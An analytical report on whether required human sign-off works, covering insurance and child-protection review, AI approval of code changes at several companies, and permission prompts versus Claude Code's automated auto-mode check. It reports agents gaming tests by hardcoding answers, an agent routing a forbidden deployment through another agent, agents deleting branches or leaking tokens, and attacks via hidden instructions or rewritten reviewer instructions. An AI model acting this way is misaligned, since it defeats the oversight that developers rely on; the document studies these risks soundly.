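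Injury-related hospital admissions fell by 21% among children whose teams had access to the score, even though the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the tool reduced the time they spent searching through family history and left more time to consider what had changed in the family. Gaps in harm between groups of children also roughly halved, though chance could explain that result.

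The trial compared teams that had the tool with teams that didn't, so it shows the value of giving people an algorithm. It didn't directly test whether the algorithm needs people, because letting the software decide alone would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills estimated statistically that people with the tool would probably have done better than the tool alone. This estimate is weaker evidence than the hospital figures but still the best available from a real public service.

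Unlike the PxDx reviewers, the agency's social workers knew things that the software didn't, discussed each case in a group of about five, and made the decision themselves instead of approving one. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of a real hiring platform, found that recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than those from AI alone, especially when the recruiters deliberated for longer. People seem most useful when they have their own information and the time to use it, but a law that only requires a person to be involved doesn't guarantee either.

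### What a reviewer offers besides accuracy

Defenders of human review reply that it serves purposes besides accuracy. Solove and Matsumi (2024) accept that people often review algorithms' output badly, but argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to weigh. *Better together* links human oversight to preventing discrimination and to fairness, in the sense of accountability and empathy. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) focuses on whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision. A refused applicant, for example, may want to explain that they missed a payment because they were in hospital. HIIG, a German research institute, found in a study of lending that human judgement matters most in ambiguous cases.

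This is a good argument for being able to reach a person, but not necessarily for having one sign every decision, as the case that opened ProPublica's investigation shows. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received a PxDx denial, signed by a Cigna doctor, for a $350 blood test. His physician had ordered the test, and it had found a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Neither Cigna doctor gave him a sensible explanation or used any discretion. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor with no stake in the answer read the file and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

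Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 285,000 of 300,000 denials would go unchallenged, so even a perfect appeal system would correct few of the errors unless wrongly denied patients were much more likely to appeal than others. The reasoning in Stanford Law School's essay implies that a company that doubles its denials should also roughly double its hours of appeal review. A right to appeal also helps rejected job applicants less than people refused a loan, because job applicants may never learn that software was involved.

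### Three ways to write the rule

The laws and proposals differ mainly in what an organisation has to show an inspector.

| What the law requires | Example | What an inspector can check | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Older state rules on insurance denials | Licence and signature | Doctors sign batches unread |
| A quality of review | SB 1120, GDPR guidelines, Article 14 | Files opened, time spent, power to overturn | Reviewers read carefully but follow the software's errors |
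| Proof that review works | Green's proposal | Detection rate, outcomes across many decisions | Tests are too easy or miss the errors that matter |

A requirement for human review is easy to enforce and makes it clear whom to contact. It also prevents full automation, however good the software becomes, and PxDx shows that the required review can involve very little checking.

A law that sets a standard for the quality of review is better, mostly because it discourages careless refusals. Logs can show that a doctor spent a second on each claim, but they can't expose the problem in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, where professionals considered every pair of applicants, had full authority to disagree with the software and still passed on its bias. Such a law should therefore work well against PxDx and much less well against a biased hiring tool.

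Only the third design tests whether the reviewer makes a difference. An insurer could mix 200 claims that independent doctors had judged payable into the queue of proposed denials. If the insurer's own doctors approved 150 of them, their detection rate would be 75%, give or take six percentage points. An employer could swap the names on otherwise identical résumés and see whether the final shortlists changed, which would reveal a bias that no recruiter could see in a single case.

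These tests have weaknesses. An organisation that writes its own test will be tempted to plant easy errors, and reviewers who expect a test may try harder than usual. The test must also cover cases that never reach a reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs the system sends for review. If the software refers only low-confidence cases, a reviewer who catches every error in them will still miss the errors in high-confidence cases. The study did not test reviewers, and it calls for research on their actual decisions.

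A proof requirement would also force lawmakers to make a choice that the other designs let them avoid. If a test showed that doctors caught almost none of the planted errors, the state could demand a better review, forbid the software, or let the software decide alone with a strong right of appeal. An insurer whose software made fewer mistakes than its doctors would have a good case for the last option. SB 1120 would not allow the insurer to remove the doctor based on that evidence, and does not require it to collect any.

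## Approval of code changes by code owners and AI reviewers

Approving a software change does not require a licence, and for most software no law requires the approver to be a person. A person usually approves changes because the company set up its tools to require it and told its auditors that it had. The company can change both the tool settings and what it tells its auditors without a change in the law. Several companies have done so, which makes software useful for studying the effect of changing a sign-off rule while the AI stays the same.

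### Pull requests and code owners

Suppose a developer at an online shop wants to speed up refunds. The developer edits a separate copy of the code and opens a pull request, a proposed change to be reviewed before it joins the main code. Automated tests run, and a colleague reads the added and deleted lines, then comments, asks for changes or approves. Once the pull request has the required approvals, someone merges it, and the shop may be running the new code a few minutes later.

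The company decides how many approvals a change needs and enters the number in the settings of GitHub or a similar platform. Any colleague with access can give an ordinary approval. The company can also keep a file that assigns parts of the code to owners, so that people who should know the code make the decision. If the payments team owns the refund code, nobody can merge a change there until someone on that team approves it, even if ten other developers already have.

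An approver who misses a bug may have to explain it to a manager, but rarely risks a lawsuit and has no licence to lose, so approvers are much less accountable than licensed engineers or auditors.

### What PCI DSS and SOC 2 require

Companies that require human approval often point to two outside standards. One is PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle payment card data. Its requirement 6.2.3.1, as reproduced on the compliance website WithPCI, says that if "manual code reviews are performed", the reviewers must be "individuals other than the originating code author" who know about secure coding, and management must approve the change before release. "Management" can mean anyone with formal accountability for releases who is neither the author nor the reviewer, so the process normally takes three people.

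The standard's accompanying notes allow code reviews to be manual, automated or both. A company must review its own software for vulnerabilities before release in every case, but requirement 6.2.3.1 adds further duties only if the company uses human reviewers.

The wording also assumes that a person wrote the code. If a developer asks an AI agent for a change and then reads the result, the developer could count as either the author or an independent reviewer. The company needs another person to review the change only if the developer counts as the author.

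PCI SSC, the council that publishes the standard, has also issued guidance on AI. The council says AI systems should not give management-level approvals because they "cannot accept or take on responsibility", and it advises against fully automating the creation and deployment of software. It does allow AI to inform an approval decision, and in its example of software patches, a person's authorisation can range from blanket approval to approval for each system. If companies may treat code the same way, a manager could approve a whole class of routine changes in advance. The guidance isn't binding, but the standard's requirements still apply to work done with AI.

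SOC 2 is a report in which an independent accountant examines a service company's controls, and business customers often ask to see one. Its criterion for changes, CC8.1, is that the company "authorizes, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves, and implements changes". The criterion requires approval but does not require the approver to be a colleague of the author, or even a person.

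The more specific requirement for a human approver comes largely from the company's description of its own controls, which the auditor tests. If the description says that a second engineer approves every change, the auditor checks a sample of changes for that approval. A missing approval goes into the report as an exception, and staff may conclude that SOC 2 requires a second engineer. If the company instead writes that software may approve low-risk changes under stated conditions, the auditor tests whether the changes met those conditions.

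Mirage Security has agreed with its auditors to sort changes into risk tiers, let AI approve the low-risk ones, and have a person review those approvals every week. An auditor can check whether the changes belonged in the low tier and whether the weekly reviews took place. But a faulty change may run for days before anyone looks at it. The company can correct a misspelled button later, but the delay matters a great deal if the change exposes customers' data. The arrangement therefore depends mostly on how well the company sorts changes into tiers. The weekly review could also become a rubber stamp, for example if someone gets through 150 approvals in an hour, which leaves 24 seconds for each.

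The customer-service software company Intercom consulted its auditors, Schellman, before it expanded automatic approval of pull requests. In *AI is approving our pull requests*, Intercom says the auditors confirmed that the process and its records meet the requirements of SOC 2 and several other frameworks. The web-hosting company Vercel kept its SOC 2 compliance when it made the same change. In *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, Vercel argues that the frameworks require a consistent, auditable process for changes, "not specifically manual peer review". Both companies benefit from this reading, but it fits the wording of SOC 2 criterion CC8.1.

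### Whose approval counts

GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, previously left comments that did not count toward a pull request's required approvals. In September 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* announced a preview that lets administrators count Copilot's approval. The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. Copilot's approval, like a person's, lapses if the author later changes the code.

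The switch could affect a lot of code, since more than 12,000 organisations run Copilot's review automatically on every pull request, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. Until the preview, a company that wanted an AI approval to count had to build its own system, as Intercom and Vercel did. Now an administrator can change a setting, which makes it easier to observe whether developers stop asking colleagues to review.

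According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot takes a project's custom review instructions from the proposed version of the code, not the version already in use. An author, or an agent acting as one, could therefore rewrite Copilot's instructions in the same pull request that Copilot is reviewing. A careful administrator would not let Copilot approve changes to those instruction files.

Every contribution to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, carries a "Signed-off-by" line. By adding it, the contributor certifies under the Developer Certificate of Origin that they wrote the code or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's open-source licence, but not that the code works.

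The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* guidance forbids AI agents to add a `Signed-off-by` line, because "only humans can legally certify" the Developer Certificate of Origin. The ban applies no matter how accurate the agent is. The guidance also makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code and for the contribution as a whole, which goes beyond what the certificate covers. The rule does not prevent someone from signing code they have not read, but it gives the maintainers a person to hold responsible.

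### Companies that let AI approve changes

Anthropic's AI model Claude writes about 80% of the code the company merges. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, explains that human reviewers became the bottleneck once most developers were running several agents at a time. Anthropic now sorts its code by risk. Several AI agents, each with a narrow task, review every pull request and can approve changes in some parts of the code, but other codebases still require strict human approval. The company logs each AI approval with the reasons for it, and people later check a sample weighted toward the riskier changes.

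Clinton reports that the share of pull requests that receive substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic required its AI reviewers to prove their findings. More comments don't necessarily mean fewer bugs. It is more useful to know that the automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic also tests its AI reviewers' detection rate by trying to slip malicious changes past them, but Clinton does not give the results. Almost none of the organisations in other fields seem to run such a test.

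Intercom reported in April 2026 that AI approved over 19% of its pull requests with no human reviewer. The system rejects large changes with a request to split them up, and any engineer can still ask for a human review. The engineer who ships a change is still accountable for the result, and must watch the change go live and be ready to reverse it.

In a pilot of just over 100 pull requests, Intercom did not have to revert any of the changes that AI had approved. But even if 2% of such changes were bad enough to revert, there would be about a 13% chance of finding none in 100. Intercom also reports that it reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend code, compared with 5.39% of those written by people. These rates depend on who wrote the code, so they don't measure how well AI reviews it. Agents drive over 93% of Intercom's pull requests, so the few that people still write may well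 be the difficult ones.

Vercel uses an AI classifier to label each pull request in its largest code repository as high or low risk. The classifier is meant to label changes to payments, authentication or security as high risk, and these still need human approval. Vercel first ran the classifier silently, then made its labels visible to everyone, and finally let a low-risk label replace human approval. Vercel reports that 61% of low-risk pull requests merged without review in the first week of that last phase. The classifier was already running before the rule changed, so Vercel's own approval requirement had been what kept those pull requests from merging without review.

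Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, and two of the 513 that a person had reviewed. At the reviewed group's rate, we would expect two or three reverts in 671 changes, and would see none by chance about 7% of the time. The result is reassuring, but it does not show that skipping review was safer. Developers also chose which changes to have reviewed, and may have picked the ones that worried them.

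The classifier's mistakes could matter more than the average revert rate. It labelled 92% of security changes as high risk, so the other 8% could skip review unless another rule caught them. Vercel has two such rules, which always require human review for changes to files with designated code owners and changes that touch at least 100 files. However, the one incident-causing rollback in the experiment involved a change that the classifier had correctly marked as high risk and a person had approved.

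Other companies report similar experiences on a smaller scale. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates reports that AI approved 500 pull requests at Customer.io with no production incidents, and that merge time fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. Stark lists the conditions for AI approval at Ona, including that the change doesn't touch databases, authentication or audit logs. A change that fails any condition goes to a person.

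StrongDM's AI team has two rules, "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans" (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). When the team relied on ordinary tests, the agents cheated, for example by writing code that always returned the answer needed to pass a test. The team now uses scenarios, which are descriptions of what users should be able to do, and keeps them outside the code so that the agents are less able to tailor their work to them. It runs thousands of scenarios an hour against imitations of services such as Slack and Google Docs, and another model estimates how often the result would satisfy a user.

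McCarthy gives no defect rates, so it is hard to judge whether testing with scenarios works as well as review. Scenarios can show that a program does what its users want, but they are less likely to reveal a security hole that no scenario exercises, or code that will be hard to change in a year.

| Organisation | What can merge without a person's approval | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Nothing | Review and sign every AI-assisted contribution |
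| Anthropic | Changes in lower-risk code | Approve critical code, check a sample of AI approvals |
| Intercom | Small changes that pass the AI review | Ship each change and answer for it |
| Vercel | Low-risk changes in its largest repository | Approve high-risk changes and those to owned files |
| StrongDM's AI team | Everything | Direct the work, without writing or reading code |

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

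In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in a week, one lasting about six hours. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* recounts a subsequent Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. The Financial Times had obtained an internal email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, and a briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" partly to AI-assisted changes.

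Amazon called the report of new approval requirements false. It said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

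Other documents suggest that Amazon at least planned more checks. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites CNBC's report that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. Managers may have proposed a sign-off rule that the company never adopted, or adopted only for some teams, but the public evidence doesn't settle this. A rule about AI-written code might not have prevented the incident Amazon described, because the AI had advised an engineer but not written the change.

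### How closely people review agents' code

The main studies of human review use public projects on GitHub. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in 2025, with 11,429 reviews in total. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between the first and second half of each person's reviews. It rose by 14.5 percentage points between the earliest and latest tenths of all reviews, but people with many reviews may weigh more heavily in the latest tenth, so the first comparison is safer.

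The average number of comments on specific lines also fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Over the same months, approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell, which makes it unlikely that reviewers had become more lenient in general. However, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a later analysis of the same trend, found no clear direction in approval of human-written changes.

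Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of code quality. If the agents improved during 2025, reviewers would have had less to comment on and been right to approve more. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the queue grew rather than because reviewers read more carefully.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for human-written ones. This seems to contradict the previous study, but both findings could be true if more of the agents' changes get a human reviewer but each reviewer looks less closely.

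The result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, 40.1% of agent pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable share for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. PCI DSS leaves the same ambiguity open.

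Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests had no recorded review, and that only AI reviewers had reviewed most of the rest. Many of those pull requests, however, came from projects without comparable human-written ones. In projects that had both kinds, their counts imply that at least one person reviewed about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones. But about 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written ones.

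*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that 79.1% of 364 merged agent pull requests had no visible exchange of feedback and no changes by a reviewer. This does not prove that nobody checked them, since some may have been correct changes that someone read carefully and approved without comment.

Companies' own records suggest that reviewers often look at code changes only briefly. Before Vercel changed its rule, 52% of human approvals had no comment, and reviewers approved 18% of pull requests in under five minutes. Appajodu and Boyapati report in *Scaling Code Reviews* that AI tools raised the volume of code at Salesforce, a business-software company, by about 30%, but reviewers stopped spending more time on the largest pull requests and sometimes spent less. These pull requests often exceeded 1,000 lines, and the company concluded that reviewers were no longer really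 engaging with them.

AI-written code can take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. This average could include both reviewers who repeatedly send poor changes back and reviewers who approve changes at once.

None of these studies measured what share of errors the reviewers caught. A reviewer can write ten comments about variable names and miss an error that takes the site down.

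### The case for ending human review

Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, argues in *The End of Code Review* (2026) that most code no longer needs a human reviewer. Researchers usually give four purposes for review: finding defects, enforcing standards, spreading knowledge about the code, and keeping the team aware of changes. Monperrus argues that agents can now serve all four more cheaply. They can trace how data moves through a whole program, run its tests, and explain changes to colleagues who did not see them.

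The second part of the argument is that human review of AI-written code gives false assurance. Agents produce long, plausible changes with subtle errors that a person reading the altered lines is unlikely to notice. As the volume grows, the review queue gets longer and people approve whatever looks right. According to Monperrus, developers at large organisations already spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and the benefit of that time shrinks as AI reviewers catch more of the defects.

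Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. An independent agent would review the rest and refer uncertain cases to a person. In an earlier version of the paper, Monperrus answers the objection that somebody must be accountable for each approval by pointing out that automated tests already block or allow releases, and nobody demands that a named person answer for every result.

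The evidence that people often fail to check supports the second part. The evidence that AI reviewers are good enough to replace them is weaker. Much of it comes from SWE-bench, which measures whether agents can fix known problems in open-source software, not whether they notice unknown ones. Monperrus concedes in the earlier version that, without a controlled comparison with human reviewers, claims about which is better rest on indirect evidence.

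Direct tests of AI reviewers have given mixed results. Vaughan (2026), in *The End of Code Review?*, reports that in June 2026 review agents together handled only about 40% of the real review tasks in the c-CRAB benchmark. Newer models may do better, but they can accept a patch even after naming its defect. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on patches that looked right but were wrong. At one setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 of the wrong patches, and it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have treated the missing behaviour as something the task did not require. A company could catch many such cases by blocking any change for which the AI names a functional problem, but this would also cause more false alarms.

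Some errors can't be detected from the code alone. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on planted bugs that broke industry conventions. One program called for aircraft maintenance only when a plane had passed its limits for both flying hours and flights, although passing either should have been enough. The reviewers' detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much the code revealed about the convention. Each experiment used only five functions, so the exact rates mean little. A human reviewer who knew nothing about aviation would probably have missed the maintenance bug too, but a code owner who knew the industry or an AI reviewer with a written specification might have caught it.

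In *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, Crosley accepts much of Monperrus's argument but replies that the human work moves from inspecting code to owning what the code is meant to do. The maintenance bug illustrates this, because somebody had to know the rule and write it down. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) argues that deciding whether to trust code is now the hard part of the job, and that the right approach differs between a lone developer with no users and a team with a ten-year-old product.

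Teams may also lose their understanding of the code, a loss that no single approval shows. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents helped people finish a first task but left them understanding the code less well. Most of the advantage disappeared when they had to extend the program without the agent. Monperrus recommends pair programming and mentoring to preserve shared knowledge. Without such practices, the people on call during an outage may be reading the code for the first time.

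### Reviewers that share the author's errors

An AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code. This is another reason to keep a human reviewer, even if the person is no better at reviewing and nobody has to take the blame.

Suppose an AI author makes 100 errors, and an AI reviewer catches 90% of the errors it can recognise. If it can recognise all of them, ten get through. If it can't recognise 20 of them because it shares the author's misunderstanding, it catches 72 of the other 80, and 28 get through. A second review by the same model would catch about seven more, leaving 21. A person who catches only half of all errors, including those 20, would leave 14. In this example, human review adds more than a second AI review as long as the person catches more than about a quarter of errors.

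Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a different AI model could supply the missing independence. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different one.

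The overlap between reviewers is more direct evidence. Two sets of reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37–46%. Different models are therefore somewhat independent, but far from fully independent. Song also cites a study of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were more alike. If that pattern holds for code review, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model will be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

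This casts some doubt on Clinton's claim that Anthropic's specialised review agents do not share blind spots. Giving each agent a narrow task and its own context should help, but if they all run on similar versions of Claude, they may still make the same mistakes. Anthropic could measure this by planting errors and counting those that every agent misses.

An AI reviewer or author may also act against its instructions. After a model upgrade at Anthropic, an agent that could investigate incidents but was not allowed to deploy fixes asked another agent to push one. Nobody had told it to ask, and the company had not anticipated that it would. A required human review stopped the change. Clinton concluded that it is better to limit what agents can access, including which other agents they can reach, than to rely on their instructions.

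An outsider can also try to manipulate an AI reviewer by hiding instructions in the code it reads. Vercel removes invisible characters that could carry such instructions, limits its classifier to two labels, and never automatically approves changes from untrusted authors. The company accepts that an attack might still get a change approved as low risk.

A human reviewer helps guard against these risks partly by being outside the system that the agents can influence. The reviewer must still be able to refuse a change and notice when something is wrong, and a colleague who approves everything within five minutes may not notice. Strict permissions can provide some of the same protection without anyone reading code, because they can stop an agent from deploying a fix itself or reaching another agent that can. Approving each command an agent runs while it works is a separate safeguard. Anthropic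 and Mirage Security sample approvals after the merge, which can reveal that an agent has started to misbehave, but by then the change is already running.

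## Permission prompts for coding agents

While a coding agent is working, it may stop and ask the developer for permission to run a command. These prompts cover harm that someone who later reviews the pull request might never see, because an agent can delete a database or upload a password without leaving any trace in the code it submits.

No licensing rule requires coding agents to show permission prompts. The company that makes the agent decides when they appear, and users can usually turn them off. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced them with an automated check as the default for most subscribers to Claude Code, its coding agent. In an earlier study by the company, the check caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

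### What the developer sees

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why an online shop's tests are failing. The agent decides it needs a missing software package, shows the installation command and waits. The developer can allow the command, allow it and similar commands from then on, or refuse. A long task can produce dozens of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the old default, under which the agent asked before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer).

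The danger often comes from an agent doing more than the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of code, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live database.

In auto mode, a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. It receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's reasoning, so that reasoning can't sway its decision. Most file reading and editing within the project skips this check. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user gets permission prompts again.

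### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for the study, which is described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The testers did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command had no effect, because only the text had changed.

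The testers refused 143 of the commands, a detection rate of 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that it had allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The person, the automated check or both caught 943 dangerous commands, so adding a person to the automated check raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. That is about one extra catch per 175 sessions, and every session in the study contained a dangerous command. Extra catches would be much rarer in ordinary work, where most sessions presumably contain none.

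The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of the 116 it missed, even though the usual hope is that a human second reader will notice what the software can't. If their catches had been independent of the software's, they would have stopped about 16 of the missed commands instead of six. Perhaps those commands also looked more harmless to a person.

The testers also refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

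### How far the result can be trusted

With so many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The setting is a bigger concern, because the testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer who could lose a week's work might read more carefully. The fall over a session looks like fatigue, but Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

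The planted commands were also meant to be clearly dangerous, whereas real mistakes can be subtler. In an earlier Anthropic test, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action at the time, so people doing real work do catch some of these mistakes.

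A detection rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, since a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the 1,053 sessions. In its earlier test on 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, which is low enough to take the 89% detection rate seriously. The developer and blogger Willison points out that auto mode would still not have prevented 11% of harmful actions.

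Anthropic was studying its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports that auto mode users among its business customers complete about 25% more pull requests. Its evidence from real use is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. If people who work on live systems prefer to approve commands themselves, as Anthropic advises for high-stakes changes, manually approved sessions would contain more of these actions even if both checks worked equally well.

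Anthropic also commissioned tests from Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, which attacked the check with synthetic cases. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the check. Apollo's test did not include people answering prompts for comparison. In an earlier independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that auto mode missed 81% of out-of-scope actions when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous. They do not consider this result comparable with Anthropic's own figures.

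### What independent researchers found

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The study had no company sponsor, and its 113 participants did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who reviewed every action individually blocked about 60% of those seven.

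Several differences could explain the gap. There were only 18 prompts, each described the action in plain language, and more than a third should have been refused. The overreach was also mild, so some approvals reflected personal preference. Of the 34 people in that group, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. Both studies were simulations in which a wrong answer had no real consequences, so low stakes alone can't account for the 13.6%.

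For a second group in Yan's experiment, a model approved eight actions by itself and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants still approved the overreach 46% of the time. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. All three groups reported feeling in control, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how much the prompts protect them.

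Professional developers describe habits closer to Anthropic's result. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than the others. The sample was not representative, and a survey can't show how many dangerous commands got through. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one practitioner described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely, and another sometimes switched the prompts off. Some still kept particular commands or credentials off limits.

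*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage by agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A command such as `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often prompts prevent damage.

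### Refusing a command and refusing a plan

Claude Code users refuse 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people approve commands by reflex but examine plans.

The number of requests is one possible reason. A task may have one plan and 60 commands, and attention fades with repetition. Yu and colleagues found a similar trend in reviews of agents' pull requests, where the share asking for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6% as reviewers gained experience. But fewer prompts may not be enough. Yan's second group answered ten prompts, most of them about overreach, instead of 18, and blocked no more overreach than the first group. However, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

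Turning down a plan also means something different from turning down a command. A user who turns down a plan can tell the agent what to change, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, so many of the 39% are probably ordinary revisions. Turning down a command interrupts work that is usually harmless. A plan also gives the user more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans and displays of file changes carry the most information, while the typical permission prompt is a single-line raw command.

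Finally, plans may have more problems than commands do. If nearly all commands are harmless, even a perfect reviewer would refuse very few, so the 3% refusal rate alone doesn't prove that users are approving commands without checking them.

The low detection rate is much better evidence. If people refuse 3% of commands in general and 13.6% of dangerous ones, they are paying some attention to the content. After 50 prompts, the refusal rate for dangerous commands drops to about 5%, hardly more than the general rate. The two rates come from different groups, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that by then people's answers barely depended on what the command would do.

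### The new default

From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had already chosen another setting. Anthropic had announced the change on August 7. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through its API or a cloud provider still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. Anthropic extended the default to outside cloud providers on September 25 and to every plan on September 28, according to its release notes (Anthropic, 2026). In late October, the company said it would also make auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps and give enterprise administrators advance notice.

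Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Auto mode uses software instead of a person to approve the agent's actions, but its default rules partly support this recommendation by blocking production releases. They also stop the agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved.

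The advice depends on people doing better on these changes than the testers did. That is plausible, because a developer who sees three prompts a week about a live database may read each one closely. But none of these studies measured the detection rate in that situation. A company could measure it by planting test commands among the high-stakes requests its engineers receive.

### A human check that only a default protected

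Many users had stopped approving commands before the default changed. By June 2026, 62% of users had either turned the prompts off at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. In those sessions, neither the reliability of the software nor anything else kept a person in review.

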